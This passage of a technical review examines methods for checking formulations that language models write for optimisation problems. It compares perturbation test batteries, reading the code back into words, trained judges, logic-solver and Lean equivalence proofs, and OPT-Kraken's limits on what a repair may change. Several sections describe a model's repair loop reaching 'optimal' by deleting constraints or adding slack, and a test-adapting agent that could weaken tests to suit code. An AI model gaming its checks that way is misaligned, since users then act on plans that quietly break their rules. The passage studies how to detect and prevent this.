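If the language model drops the loaf minimum but keeps the cake rule, the best plan is still 50 loaves and 25 cakes, with a profit of 225, so the formulation would pass an objective-value match. A crush test reveals the error by raising the minimum from 30 loaves to 1,000. The correct formulation becomes infeasible, since 1,000 loaves need 1,000 oven hours, but the formulation without the minimum still returns 225.

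However, this test requires knowing that the correct formulation would become infeasible. Li and Hai find this out by solving a declared formulation, a human-written version of the problem with all its constraints. The test needs no threshold, but it relies on a reference that companies usually lack.

If the language model drops the cake rule instead, none of the six classes finds the error:

- The direction test raises the permitted share of cakes and checks that profit does not fall. Without the rule, the profit stays at 235, and the test allows "no change".
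- The curvature test passes because the remaining formulation is still a linear program.
- The crush tests cover only the oven hours and the loaf minimum, and both are still in the code.
- In the prohibitive-limit test, the profit without cakes is 200 with or without the rule.
- The annihilation test does not apply to a problem that maximises profit.
- The exchange test does not apply because loaves have a minimum and cakes do not.

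ReLoop's simpler test finds this error, but a sound test for it is also possible. In the correct formulation, setting the permitted share of cakes to zero allows no cakes, so it must give the same profit as fixing the number of cakes at zero. Both give 200. The formulation without the rule fails this test because it gives 235 when the share is set to zero and 200 when the number is fixed at zero.

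The same test gives no false alarm when a cake earns only 2, because all four profits are then 200. In that case it would also accept the formulation without the cake rule, since the rule does not affect the best plan. Li and Hai do not include such a test, but the example suggests that adding one could help their battery find more missing ratio rules without losing soundness.

### How many errors the battery finds

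Li and Hai measured detection by planting single errors in the 326 correct formulations, which gave 6,947 faulty versions. The table shows the five types they call core errors. The first column of results uses the human-written formulation to establish the preconditions. The second uses only information available in practice. The last shows results for their version of ReLoop's test. The totals in the last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

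| Planted error | Battery with a human-written formulation | Battery without one | Threshold test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint left out | 42.9% | 0.0% | 86.8% |
| Inequality reversed | 73.3% | 49.6% | 63.6% |
| Two limits swapped | 41.4% | 16.5% | 62.9% |
| Objective term left out | 44.2% | 19.9% | 89.8% |
| Maximise and minimise confused | 100.0% | 100.0% | 56.4% |
| All core errors | 56.1% | 29% | 74% |
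| Correct formulations flagged | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |

The battery gave no false alarms, as expected from the theorem. The threshold test flags more than half of all formulations, so its high detection rates alone are weak evidence that it can find errors. It flags 56.4% of formulations with confused objectives, hardly more than the 54.9% of correct formulations it flags. For missing constraints, the difference is 32 points, so a warning is informative about the errors that ReLoop's tests were designed to find.

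Li and Hai separately examined five error types that the battery can detect reliably only under stated preconditions, including missing constraints, missing objective terms and hard-coded numbers. The battery found 70.0% of the errors whose preconditions were confirmed using the human-written formulation, and 23.5% of the others. It found all 270 missing constraints for which a crush test was certain to work.

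It found no missing constraints without the human-written formulation. The tests then have to take their preconditions from the program being tested, and a program that has lost a constraint contains no evidence that the constraint should be there. The relevant figure for a repair loop that may have deleted a constraint to reach "optimal" is therefore 0.0%, and the headline rates of 56.1% and 70.0% are too optimistic.

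A check in Li and Hai's system partly fills this gap. The language model first lists the numbers in the text, then writes the formulation in a format that refers to each number by a label. Before solving, the system rejects any formulation that leaves out a listed number, so it would reject a bakery formulation without the 30-loaf minimum. Ratios are exempt because, in this format, the model writes them directly into the constraints. Both this check and the battery would therefore miss an omitted cake rule.

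### Errors the battery cannot see

Some constraints contain no number to change. Li and Hai give an example in which a company chooses which of three depots to open. The best plan opens two, Brook and Carle, and costs 2,760 a week. When they deleted the rule that Brook can ship goods only if it is open, the cost fell to 2,150. The difference of 610 is the cost of operating Brook. The battery found nothing wrong. According to Li and Hai, execution catches this error instead, but only someone who already knows that the answer should be 2,760 would notice it.

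ReLoop's cost test would give a warning here, because Brook's operating cost no longer affects the answer. But the threshold test also gave four warnings about the correct formulation. One concerned the capacity of the third depot, Aston, which the best plan leaves closed. A user would see warnings in both cases and have to work out which mattered.

No test can detect a constraint that makes no difference in any of the runs. Li and Hai prove this for superfluous constraints that do not restrict the plan under any of the data they try, and the same reasoning applies to missing constraints. *Beyond Objective Equivalence* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that checking whether objective values match has the same weakness.

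Extreme data reduce this problem because they make more constraints matter. Of 5,545 planted errors that the battery could in principle detect, 1,321 left the optimal value unchanged. Objective-value match would accept all 1,321, but the battery found 40.4% of them. That figure again depends on the human-written formulation.

A number that is consistently too large is also hard to detect. Suppose two products each take one hour, the factory has ten hours, and the products earn 3 and 5. The right answer is 50. If the code multiplies the first product's profit by ten, the answer is 300, but the answer still moves in the right direction whenever that profit changes. Swapping the two products' data reveals the error, because the answer changes to 500 when it should stay the same. In the experiment, the battery found 38.8% of such errors, nearly all of them through exchange tests.

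If the code multiplies the entire objective by a constant factor, no test in the battery can detect it. The error doesn't change the plan, but it makes the reported profit wrong.

The battery is also weaker at testing profits than costs. Making a product extremely expensive in a problem that minimises costs has the same effect as removing it, but setting a product's profit to zero does not. If loaves earned nothing, the bakery would still bake them, because the cake rule requires two loaves for every cake. The battery therefore has no equivalent test for a missing revenue term.

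### When a language model reads the roles from the text

Both methods use the solver to measure the response, but they rely on a language model to decide which response to expect. In ReLoop, the language model that wrote the code also lists the constraints. If it overlooked the cake rule when writing the code, it may overlook it again when listing the constraints, and ReLoop would then not test for it. Asking for the list separately gives the language model another chance to notice the rule, but Lian and colleagues acknowledge that the two failures may be correlated. They did not test using a different language model to write the list.

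In Li and Hai's system, mistakes in reading the text also cause false alarms. They had Qwen2.5-7B assign the roles and write the formulations for NL4OPT problems. The battery flagged 155 of the 562 formulations that had the correct optimal value. A language model and then human reviewers examined these cases. Five flags exposed a misused number, and another 31 fell on formulations that were wrong in some other way. The remaining 119 (76.8%) were faithful to the text. Most of these false alarms occurred because Qwen had given a number the wrong role, for example by labelling the hours per product as a requirement.

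The theorem still holds in these cases, but only for the roles that the language model assigned. If those roles are wrong, a correct formulation can fail. Of 562 formulations with the right value, 21% were wrongly flagged for this reason, compared with none when the roles came from human annotations.

Li and Hai then added a filter that skips a test if the formulation uses the number in a different place from the one its role implies. This reduced the 155 flags to 13, but it also reduced the share of wrong-value formulations that the battery found from 27.6% to 15.9%. The filter skips the test whether the role or the formulation is mistaken, so it suppresses flags for some real errors along with the false alarms.

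### False alarms against missed errors

A false alarm wastes some time if a person reviews each warning, but it can remove a correct answer if the system automatically discards or repairs the formulation.

Li and Hai measured the second effect by having Qwen2.5-7B write eight formulations per problem. On MAMO-EasyLP, a simple vote for the most common optimal value gave the right answer for 43.6% of problems. When they first discarded formulations that failed the threshold test, accuracy fell to 29.8%, losing 99 problems that the simple vote had solved and gaining ten that it had missed. Filtering with the battery gave 42.4%, which is not statistically significantly different from the simple vote. ReLoop avoids much of this damage because it keeps the original program unless a repair passes its checks.

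The calculation is different when a person reviews the flags. Li and Hai pooled the Qwen results from four benchmarks and compared the cost of reviewing a flag with the cost of using a wrong formulation. Reviewing the battery's flags was worthwhile if a wrong formulation cost more than 1.41 times as much as a review. The threshold test produced 3,508 flags, compared with the battery's 1,094, but it also found more errors. It became the cheaper choice once a wrong formulation cost at least 1.75 times as much as a review.

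That is a low standard for a plan that someone will act on. For a company with someone to check the warnings, these results favour the noisier test, although Li and Hai emphasise the advantages of their own test. Their calculation leaves out one of those advantages. When a sound test fails, it identifies the number and the rule that number violates, so the review is quicker.

The comparison also depends on how often the language model is wrong. About two thirds of the formulations in that calculation had the wrong value. Suppose instead that five in 100 formulations are missing a constraint and the other 95 are correct. At the rates in the table, the threshold test would flag about four of the five and 52 of the 95. A person would review about 13 formulations for each error found, so the test would be worth using only if a wrong formulation cost more than 13 reviews.

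A strong language model can find more errors than either kind of test. Li and Hai had DeepSeek V4 Flash compare each of 108 faulty and 60 correct formulations with the text five times and took the majority verdict.

| Method | Faulty formulations flagged (of 108) | Correct formulations flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Battery with a human-written formulation | 63 | 0 |
| Threshold test | 88 | 34 |
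| DeepSeek V4 Flash, majority of five | 105 | 7 |

The battery found only one error that DeepSeek missed, but it proved 62 of the errors that DeepSeek also reported. Many of DeepSeek's false alarms concerned formulations that allowed fractions, as the human annotations also did. A system could therefore send a formulation back for repair when the formulation fails a sound test and the roles are right, and ask a person about the language model's other objections before changing anything.

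## Checking a repaired formulation against its text, tests or a reference

Checking for a missing constraint requires information from outside the program. This information can come from a separate list of the written rules, from tests, from a language model that rereads the text, or from a trusted formulation.

### Testing one plan or every allowed plan

Suppose someone other than the model doing the repairs has listed the bakery's rules: at most 100 oven hours, at least 30 loaves, and at most half as many cakes as loaves. The simplest check tests the returned plan against each rule. After a repair deletes the cake rule from the formulation, the solver returns 30 loaves and 35 cakes. Thirty loaves allow only 15 cakes, so the plan fails the check.

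This check finds a missing rule only if the best plan breaks it. If a cake earned 2 instead of 5, the same faulty formulation would return 100 loaves and no cakes. That plan obeys all three rules, so the check would pass, and the error might go unnoticed until the price of cakes rose.

A stronger test covers every plan that the formulation allows. It keeps the repaired constraints but replaces the profit with the amount by which a plan breaks the cake rule:

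```
maximise     y – 0.5x
subject to   x + 2y ≤ 100
             x      ≥  30
             y      ≥   0
```

The maximum is 20, at 30 loaves and 35 cakes, so the formulation does not enforce the rule. This calculation does not use profits. For any rule of the form a·x ≤ b, the solver maximises a·x – b. If the maximum is zero or less, every allowed plan obeys the rule, at least with the current data. If it is positive, the solver returns a plan that breaks the rule, which a user can inspect.

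The table shows the results of this test for the five edits that made the infeasible bakery draft feasible. Each number is the largest violation among all the plans that the edited formulation allows.

| Edit | Oven hours | Loaf minimum | Cake rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the swapped rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete the swapped rule | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Delete the loaf minimum | 0 | 30 | 50 |
| Raise the oven hours to 150 | 50 | 0 | 45 |
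| Add a penalised slack to the swapped rule | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The test reveals the slack in the last row without anyone having to read the code. It also works when a correct formulation expresses the rule in an unusual way, because it checks which plans are allowed rather than how the constraints are written.

To check a conditional rule, an every-plan test must also set the case in which the rule applies. In Li and Hai's depot example, the code had lost the rule that the Brook depot can ship goods only if it is open, and none of their sound tests detected this. An every-plan test would set Brook as closed and maximise its shipments. A maximum above zero would prove that the rule is missing.

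Each rule needs its own solver run, which can be slow for problems with whole-number variables. However, the solver can stop as soon as it finds a plan that breaks the rule or proves that the maximum cannot exceed zero.

If the list is complete and no maximum is above zero, the formulation allows no plan that the text forbids. It may still forbid plans that the text allows. To check for this, a user can fix the variables at the values of a plan known to be acceptable, such as last week's, and solve again. A correct bakery formulation allows 50 loaves and 25 cakes and gives a profit of 225, so this run also checks the objective. The formulation with 150 oven hours makes this plan infeasible because it still contains the swapped rule.

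All these checks depend on matching the words "loaves" and "cakes" to the right variables, and none can detect a rule missing from the list.

### Tests written by language models

*An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models* (Zadorojniy, Wasserkrug and Farchi, 2025) uses language models to write the tests. The first of the four agents in this IBM Research system defines how any program must report its plan, in business terms such as the number of units to make, so that the same tests can run on formulations with different variables. The second writes tests from the problem text, and the third writes an optimisation model. The process repeats until the optimisation model passes all the tests or the system reaches its limit. This took between two and three rounds on average.

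The fourth agent uses mutation testing, a method from software engineering, to measure how sensitive the tests are. It makes one small change to the model, for example turning x + y ≤ 8 into x + y ≤ 7, and runs the tests again. If a test fails, the tests have caught the change.

Zadorojniy and colleagues tried this on 97 textbook problems, with two altered models per problem. The tests caught 76% of the changes when OpenAI's o1-preview did all the work, and 69% when the weaker GPT-4o wrote the optimisation models. By their formula, the margin of error for a sample this size is about ten percentage points, so the difference may be due to chance.

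These scores may be too optimistic for dropped constraints. Zadorojniy and colleagues prove that if d of a formulation's m constraints restrict the best plan, the tests catch a random change to one constraint with probability at least d/m. They assume that changing one of those d constraints makes the old best plan infeasible. This can happen when a limit falls from 8 to 7, but not when a change loosens or deletes the limit. For example, a plan of 50 loaves and 25 cakes is still allowed after the cake rule is deleted. They do not report separate scores for changes that loosen a constraint.

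Good test data can make up for some of this. With 100 oven hours, a bakery formulation that omits the 30-loaf minimum still returns the correct plan of 50 loaves and 25 cakes. With 50 oven hours, it returns 25 loaves and 12.5 cakes, which breaks the minimum. Counting the loaves is enough to catch this error, even if the best plan for 50 hours is unknown.

A high mutation score does not show that the tests match the text. Suppose the test writer and the model writer both misread the cake rule as requiring two cakes per loaf. The model would pass the tests, and the tests could still catch most small changes to it. The design makes a shared misreading more likely because the agent that writes the model also sees the tests.

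In a further experiment, Zadorojniy and colleagues ran the tests on nine models from outside the system that wrote the tests. They chose problems where the model's answer differed from the benchmark's reference solution, then inspected each model by hand. Two were wrong, one because of a reversed inequality and the other because it allowed fractions of items that come only in whole units. Both failed the tests, as did two of the seven correct models. Nine cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but false alarms like these would be a problem for a system that automatically repairs every model that fails.

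Another agent first adapted the tests to each model's interface, and it got all nine sets of tests to run. Because it could see each model's code while doing this, it could also have weakened a test to suit the code. Ruling that out would require a separate review of the adapted tests.

### Five checks from inventory theory

*OptiRepair* applies five checks from inventory theory to formulations of supply chains in which goods pass from a factory through up to three intermediate stages to a retailer. The researchers planted ten types of error in working formulations and asked language models to repair them. A repaired formulation that the solver reported as "optimal" then had to pass the five checks. If it failed, the language model had up to three more attempts.

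The last column of the table gives the number of planted error types for which the researchers used each check.

| Check | A plan or formulation fails if | Error types |
|---|---|---|
| Stable stock | The standard deviation of a stage's stock is more than twice its average | 6 |
| Order swings along the chain | The variance of a supplier stage's orders is more than three times that of customer demand | 0 |
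| Place of stock | The retailer's average stock exceeds a quarter of average demand while the other stages hold almost none | 6 |
| Costs | Holding costs rise towards the factory, or a cost in the code differs from the problem's data | 9 |
| Smooth orders | The largest change between two periods is at least five times the average order | 1 |

The researchers left out a check when correct repairs would also fail it. This was sensible in an experiment, but it depended on knowing which error they had planted. A company wouldn't know which error its model contained, so it would have to accept more false alarms or use fewer checks. The check on order swings applied to none of the ten error types, so only four checks affected the results.

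On 284 test problems, 22 commercial and open models restored feasibility in 27.6% of cases on average. Of those repairs, 76.3% passed the checks, and *OptiRepair* concludes that roughly one feasible repair in four violates supply-chain theory. But three of the models failed mostly because they did not follow the required output format. Without them, the average pass rate is 86.7%, so closer to one in eight fails. The best pair of specially trained small models restored feasibility in 97.2% of all cases and passed the checks in 81.7% of all cases, so about 44 of its 276 feasible repairs still failed.

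A repair can pass these checks and still be wrong. According to the paper, a relaxed capacity limit may let one stage order ten times what it can physically handle. None of the five checks compares orders with the capacity given in the problem text, so a steady order far above capacity could pass them all. A test that checks every plan against the capacity limit would catch this error.

### Reading the code back into words

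In *SAC-Opt*, Zhang and colleagues use language models to compare the code with the text. The first call lists the problem's parameters, variables, constraints and objective. The second writes code for each constraint from its sentence in this list. The third describes in words what the code does, and the fourth checks whether that description means the same as the original sentence. If the meanings differ, the system rewrites only that piece of code, for up to five rounds.

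In the bakery example, the list would contain "at most half as many cakes as loaves". Translating the swapped code back into words would give "at most half as many loaves as cakes", and the mismatch would trigger a new attempt at the cake rule. The comparison doesn't use the solver, so the method works just as well on a draft for which the solver returns "optimal".

With GPT-4o, these corrections raised average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 72.6% to 81.2%. The largest gain was on ComplexLP, from 63.8% to 79.6%. As a last step, SAC-Opt also repairs code after solver errors. Without that step, average accuracy was 77.7%, so debugging added 3.5 points and comparison with the text added 8.5. Zhang and colleagues scored the final answers against the benchmarks' reference solutions, which makes the gain more convincing than one measured by the system's own judge. With the weaker Qwen2.5-72B,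 comparison with the text added 3 to 9 points on each benchmark.

The results depend heavily on how well the two sentences are compared. Zhang and colleagues also tried a cheaper version, in which a small language model turns both sentences into lists of numbers and a program measures how similar the lists are. Average accuracy was 74.2%, less than two points better than with no correction. On one benchmark of simple problems, this version made 4.6 corrections per problem, compared with 1.1 for the version that used GPT-4o as the judge. A likely reason is that sentences with similar wording can have different meanings, as in the two versions of the cake rule above, which use exactly the same words in a different order.

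The method has two gaps that matter for repair loops. As in ReLoop, if the first call leaves a rule out of its list, no later step checks for it. Debugging also comes last, so a repair could drop a constraint that had already passed the comparison, and the published procedure does not compare the code with the text again. Debugging was rare in the experiments, with at most 0.31 attempts per problem on average, so the second gap probably had little effect on the scores.

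The same language model makes all the calls, so it can also repeat one misunderstanding in every call. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked the judge's individual decisions against human ones. The gain in accuracy shows that the judge is useful, but it doesn't show how many errors the judge misses.

### Training a model to recognise correct formulations

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate judge for SemOPT. This reward model is a language model with four billion parameters that reads a problem and a program and returns a score. To train it, they sampled programs for problems with known answers and sorted them by whether they returned the right optimal value. They then deliberately added errors to correct programs to produce more wrong ones. The training minimises:

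```
loss  =  – log σ( R(P, correct program) – R(P, wrong program) )
```

Here R is the score, P is the problem and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the correct program scores much higher than the wrong one.

When the trained judge compared a correct program with a wrong one, it gave the correct one the higher score 74% of the time on NL4Opt, 82% on ComplexLP and 83% on ComplexOR. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The same small model without this training was right between 55% and 62% of the time, and GPT-4.1 Nano, which wrote the programs, between 60% and 70%. Training helped considerably, but the judge still rated the wrong program higher in roughly one comparison in five.

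SemOPT accepts a first draft if its score is high enough. Otherwise it searches through modelling strategies, mathematical models and programs, using the scores to decide which to develop further. The table shows the effects of the judge and the search separately. The numbers of problems solved are calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | IndustryOR (of 42) | ComplexLP (of 111) | ComplexOR (of 18) |
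|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 20 | 46 | 8 |
| Trained judge chooses among independent drafts | 22 | 56 | 8 |
| Search with a general language model as judge | 25 | 87 | 11 |
| Search with the trained judge | 27 | 92 | 12 |

Most of the improvement came from the search. Replacing a general judge with the trained one solved another eight of the 171 problems. A judge can choose a correct formulation only if the system has produced one, and a small model's independent drafts often didn't include one.

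The training labels can be inconsistent when a constraint is dropped. A sampled program that omits a constraint counts as correct if it still returns the right value. If the constraint was removed deliberately to create an error, the program counts as wrong even if its value stays the same. Zhou and colleagues recognise the limits of objective-value match, and also evaluated the finished system on 100 problems by comparing formulations and having people inspect them. It outperformed the strongest specially trained rival on those measures too.

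### Comparing two formulations with a logic solver

A trusted formulation of the same problem allows a much stricter check. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal (2026), in *SOVER*, use a program called Z3, which determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. A language model first matches the variables of the two formulations. Z3 then searches for two kinds of counterexample:

1. a plan that one formulation allows and the other forbids;
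2. two plans that the formulations' objectives rank in a different order.

If neither exists, the formulations have the same best plans. If the bakery's cake rule is missing, Z3 can find a plan that only the faulty formulation allows, such as 30 loaves and 16 cakes, even if that plan is not the best one.

Bhattacharyya and Baranwal illustrate the advantage with a workshop that has 100 machine hours. A desk earns 50 and a bookshelf 30, each takes one hour, and the workshop can sell at most 70 bookshelves. The best plan is 100 desks and no bookshelves, for a profit of 5,000. A formulation that omits the bookshelf limit has the same best plan and profit, so it passes an objective-value match. If bookshelves earned 60, the correct profit would be 5,700, from 30 desks and 70 bookshelves, but the faulty formulation would give 6,000, from 100 bookshelves. SOVER rejects the faulty formulation in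 both cases, because it allows 80 bookshelves and the correct one does not.

SOVER correctly rejected 241 of 243 pairs in which one formulation lacked constraints that did not affect the observed best plan. That figure alone is weak evidence, because several crude methods did equally well but also rejected most of the equivalent pairs. The last column shows how many of 1,449 equivalent pairs each method accepted.

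| Method | Pairs with dropped constraints rejected (of 243) | Equivalent pairs accepted (of 1,449) |
|---|---|---|
| SOVER | 241 | 1,446 |
| EquivaMap | 197 | 1,260 |
| Comparison of the formulations as graphs | 243 | 651 |
| Gemini with step-by-step reasoning | 240 | 638 |
| Simple prompt to a language model | 243 | 432 |
| Exact text comparison | 243 | 324 |

SOVER rejects the faulty formulations and still accepts equivalent ones that look different. EquivaMap, an earlier system, uses a language model to match the variables and then checks whether a best plan of one formulation is also best in the other, so it is more likely than SOVER to miss a difference in a constraint that does not limit the best plan.

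The test took 0.03 seconds on average on small problems, not counting the time the language model needed to match the variables. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal warn that the time can grow exponentially for industrial models with thousands of whole-number variables and constraints. A wrong match between variables can also make the comparison fail. SOVER compares formulations of a fixed size, so a result for three products does not show that the same code is right for ten.

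### Proofs that cover all data

Robbins, Lawless and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, address that last limit with Lean, the proof assistant. An AI agent translates both formulations into Lean and tries to prove that they match for every possible set of data. The proof has to supply rules for converting plans in both directions and show that:

- every plan the reference allows becomes a plan the new formulation allows;
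- every plan the new formulation allows becomes a plan the reference allows;
- conversion preserves the order of the objective values, so a better plan stays better.

A dropped constraint usually makes the second condition impossible to prove. In the bakery example, the plan to make 30 loaves and 35 cakes would have to be converted into one that obeys the cake rule and has the same profit. No such plan exists, because profit cannot exceed 225 under the correct formulation.

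In a test on 54 pairs of formulations for hard problems such as the travelling salesman problem, FLARE with Claude Opus 5 proved all 42 valid pairs and none of the 12 invalid ones. Objective-value match accepted seven of the 12 invalid pairs and rejected two of the 42 valid ones. EquivaMap accepted five invalid pairs and rejected five valid ones.

In three of the invalid pairs, an added constraint removes valid plans for some data. One constraint, proposed by an AI system called EvoCut for the travelling salesman problem, forbids round trips of exactly three cities that include the first city. This is harmless with four or more cities, but with three it removes every possible trip. EvoCut had accepted the constraint after trying it on particular examples. Robbins and colleagues found five such invalid constraints from EvoCut and four other faulty formulations in earlier research.

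On average, a proof took almost seven minutes and cost $1.18. If the agent finds no proof, the result is inconclusive, because the formulations may still match. The guarantee also depends on an accurate translation into Lean. A faulty translation would lead to a valid proof about the wrong formulation, although reviews of the translations found no such case.

Robbins and colleagues also tested a cheaper version, FLARE-NL, which gives a language model both formulations and the definition of a match but asks for no proof. Claude Opus 5 judged all 54 pairs correctly in each of three runs, at about five cents and 14 seconds per pair. When the researchers removed the unstated assumptions from the prompt and let the model supply its own, it accepted an average of two of the 12 invalid pairs. Business descriptions leave many assumptions unstated, so the model probably would not get a perfect score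 on them.

### How objective-value match errs in both directions

The FLARE results show that equal optimal values are weak evidence when the pairs are chosen to be difficult. Errors are rarer among ordinary outputs, where Wu and colleagues found them in only about 1% of formulations with the right value. But if a company runs the same code every week with new prices and orders, a constraint that was inactive during the check may eventually become active, and an error in it could then change the result.

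The same weakness affects robust optimisation, which looks for a plan that still works if some of the data turn out worse than expected. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models*, score a formulation by whether its optimal value is within 0.0001 of the reference. Suppose the workshop's limit on bookshelves could fall from 70 to 60. A formulation that ignored this risk would still return 100 desks and the reference profit of 5,000, so it would count as correct. The researchers list stronger equivalence checks among their directions for future work.

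Objective-value match also rejects some correct formulations. A program that measures profit in cents returns a value 100 times as large as one that uses dollars, although the plan is the same. The seven correct models that Zadorojniy and colleagues identified also gave different answers from the benchmark's, so a mismatch needs investigation before it counts as a silent failure.

### Which checks work without a reference

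A company with a new problem has no trusted formulation, so it cannot use SOVER or FLARE to check the first version. The draft that entered the repair loop cannot serve as the reference, because an infeasible draft allows no plans. Last year's formulation can serve as a reference if a specialist has approved it and only the data have changed.

In other cases, the every-plan test gives the strongest result, because the solver proves for each listed rule whether the formulation enforces it. The main risk is an incomplete or mistaken list. A language model can draft the list from the text before any repair begins, and the user can correct it in ordinary language. The bakery's owner would probably notice if the cake rule were missing from a list of three. Omissions would be harder to spot among 300 rules, and showing each rule beside the sentence it comes from would help.

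A language model can help find possible errors in the code, and the solver can then test many of them. If the language model flags the cake rule as unenforced, an every-plan test can show whether the code enforces it. The solver cannot determine whether the text contains the rule, so a person has to settle any dispute about what the text means.

Past plans and tests with different data can find errors that a list of rules doesn't cover, such as an invented constraint or a wrong profit figure. Perturbation tests can also flag numbers that seem to have no effect. Each of these methods has produced or could produce false alarms, so it is better to ask a person about a warning than to start another automatic repair. No study appears to have measured how many weakened repairs these methods would catch together. The closest evidence is SAC-Opt's gain of 8.5 points, which came from comparing code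 with a list of rules that nobody outside the system had checked.

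## Restricting what a repair may change

The checks in the last two sections test a formulation after the language model has changed it. A system can also limit what the language model may change. If a repair may change only the part that contradicts the problem text, the language model cannot make the bakery draft feasible by deleting the loaf minimum or adding oven hours.

### How OPT-Kraken limits a repair

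Wu and colleagues built such a system, OPT-Kraken. It takes a problem text, a formulation and its solver code, and tries to correct errors in the formulation and code without damaging what is already right.

The first step uses only the text. A language model lists the requirements, quotes the words that support each one, and assigns every clause of the text to a requirement or to background. An ordinary program confirms that each quotation occurs in the text and marks any clause the language model left out. The numbers go into a separate list under similar rules. Because this step does not use the draft, a draft with an invented fleet of 125 vehicles cannot change the 100 in the list.

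The language model then compares both lists with the draft. It looks for requirements missing from the formulation, parts of the formulation that the text does not support, and differences between the formulation and the code. It does not receive the solver's status, error messages or objective value, so it cannot loosen a constraint in response to an infeasible result. Each comparison ends with the label "clean", "error" or, if the evidence is too weak, "unresolved".

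OPT-Kraken limits each repair to the smallest scope that can correct the error. If the formulation is right, only the code may change. If a few named parts of the formulation are wrong, only those parts and the matching code may change. The system rebuilds the whole formulation from the text only if it has evidence that local edits cannot work, for example because a family of variables is missing. A failed local repair does not count as evidence.

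An ordinary program then writes a contract for each local edit. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the draft that has 5B ≤ 2A instead of 5B ≥ 2A. In simplified form, the contract is:

```
source            "B's output must be at least 2/5 of A's output"
may change        the constraint "ratio"
before            5B – 2A ≤ 0
after             5B – 2A ≥ 0
must not change   everything else
```

The repair reverses one inequality sign and leaves the coefficients, profits, capacity and variable types alone.

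Before accepting a repair, the system runs the new code and checks that only permitted parts have changed. A language model also compares the result with the text and returns "pass", "fail" or "unsure". The system discards the repair and keeps the previous version unless the model returns "pass". The system accepts "infeasible" as a result, so it can keep a correct formulation of an impossible request.

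If the system has accepted no controlled repair, the language model may make one final direct repair without a contract, but that repair must pass a separate audit.

OPT-Kraken's rules for 24 types of error specify the evidence that each kind of edit needs. The table applies them to the five edits of the bakery draft.

| Edit | Evidence required | In the bakery's text |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the swapped cake rule | A sentence giving the right ratio | Present |
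| Delete the swapped rule | Proof that the rule serves no requirement | Absent: the text limits cakes |
| Delete the loaf minimum | The same proof | Absent: the bakery owes 30 loaves |
| Raise the oven hours to 150 | A source for the new number | Absent: the text gives 100 |
| Add a penalised slack | Text that allows exceptions and sets their price | Absent |

Only the correct repair meets its requirement. The rules also forbid treating infeasibility alone as evidence of an error in meaning. The language model can still misapply the rules. In the problem with a stated total of 500, the formulation that replaced that total with "at least 500" was still unfaithful after OPT-Kraken finished.

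### Wrong outputs corrected and correct ones broken

Wu and colleagues tested OPT-Kraken on 801 outputs from six benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Flash had written each formulation and then its code, without worked examples. Accuracy, judged by objective value or solver status, rose from 44.8% to 64.9%. OPT-Kraken corrected 36.9% of the wrong outputs, which they call the rescue rate, and broke 0.6% of the correct ones.

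The table compares it with simpler methods and with versions that lack one component. Most of the counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Wrong outputs corrected (of 442) | Correct outputs broken (of 359) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt to find and fix errors | 94 | 1 | 56.4% |
| One prompt with step-by-step checking | 113 | 10 | 57.7% |
| Separate diagnosis, repair and review | 118 | 30 | 55.8% |
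| OPT-Kraken | 163 | 2 | 64.9% |
| Without the requirement and data lists and their comparisons | 55 | 12 | 50.2% |
| Without the choice of scope | 91 | 4 | 55.7% |
| Without contracts | 108 | 4 | 57.8% |

The lists and the comparisons based on them made the largest difference. Contracts helped the system correct more outputs, but the difference between two and four broken outputs is too small to show that they prevented damage. The version without contracts still had the final audit, which may prevent most of the damage. OPT-Kraken sent 53 correct outputs for possible repair, and 51 of them were still correct at the end.

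The results are weaker evidence about dropped constraints. Among the classified errors in outputs that OPT-Kraken corrected, 66.4% were code that did not properly build the formulation, and only 1.8% were missing constraints. A loop that returned error messages might have fixed many of the coding faults too, but Wu and colleagues did not test one on these outputs. The three simpler methods in the table received no feedback from running the code.

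Their results for OptiMUS and SAC-Opt are more useful here, because both systems already debug their code. OPT-Kraken raised OptiMUS's accuracy from 51.7% to 60.4% and SAC-Opt's from 48.1% to 57.2%, and broke 1.0% of each system's correct outputs. Missing constraints made up 11.0% of the errors it identified in the OptiMUS outputs, though Wu and colleagues do not report how many of those it corrected.

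Specialists also reviewed 339 of the wrong DeepSeek outputs before and after repair, without knowing which version was which. The text was clear enough to judge 330 of them. Nine of these were faithful to the text before repair and 171 afterwards, and only one changed from faithful to unfaithful. This is good evidence that the repairs improved the formulations and code as well as the scores. However, 158 were unfaithful both before and after, so a user would need to know which outputs the system had failed to repair.

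### ReLoop's guards

ReLoop has simpler guards. Lian and colleagues added a check against invented data. It blocks code that redefines the data table or changes an entry in it, as well as two Python modules that give access to the operating system. If a repair breaks these rules, the language model gets one more attempt.

The appendix lists one exception, which lets a repair reload the data table from a block of text on the grounds that this only rereads existing data. As described, the check does not compare the new text with the old, so a repair could load a table with 125 vehicles instead of 100. The prompt instructs the language model not to change hard-coded numbers without evidence, but the check as described covers only the data table.

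A second guard compares objective values. ReLoop undoes a repair and stops if the new program crashes, returns a worse status or moves the objective by more than 4%. This limits the damage from a false alarm, but it can also reject a correct repair. In the bakery, a formulation without the cake rule gives a profit of 235, and restoring the rule lowers it to 225:

```
|225 – 235| / 235  =  4.26%
```

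Under the printed rule, ReLoop would discard a correct repair prompted by its own perturbation test. The appendix repeats the 4% limit without an exception for this case. Lian and colleagues have published their code, so users can check whether it follows the printed rule.

A real repair by OPT-Kraken would have failed the same test by a wide margin. A pet-food company earns 0.65 per pack of one product and 0.45 per pack of the other, but the draft had 1.15 and 0.65. Correcting these figures lowered the best plan's calculated earnings from 122,500 to 77,500, a drop of 36.7%, but did not change the plan.

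ReLoop's perturbation tests led to some correct repairs on MAMO-ComplexLP. If the code follows the printed rule, no accepted repair changed the objective by more than 4%. That is possible, but the rule would reject many corrections of serious errors, such as the large deviations that Lian and colleagues found on IndustryOR.

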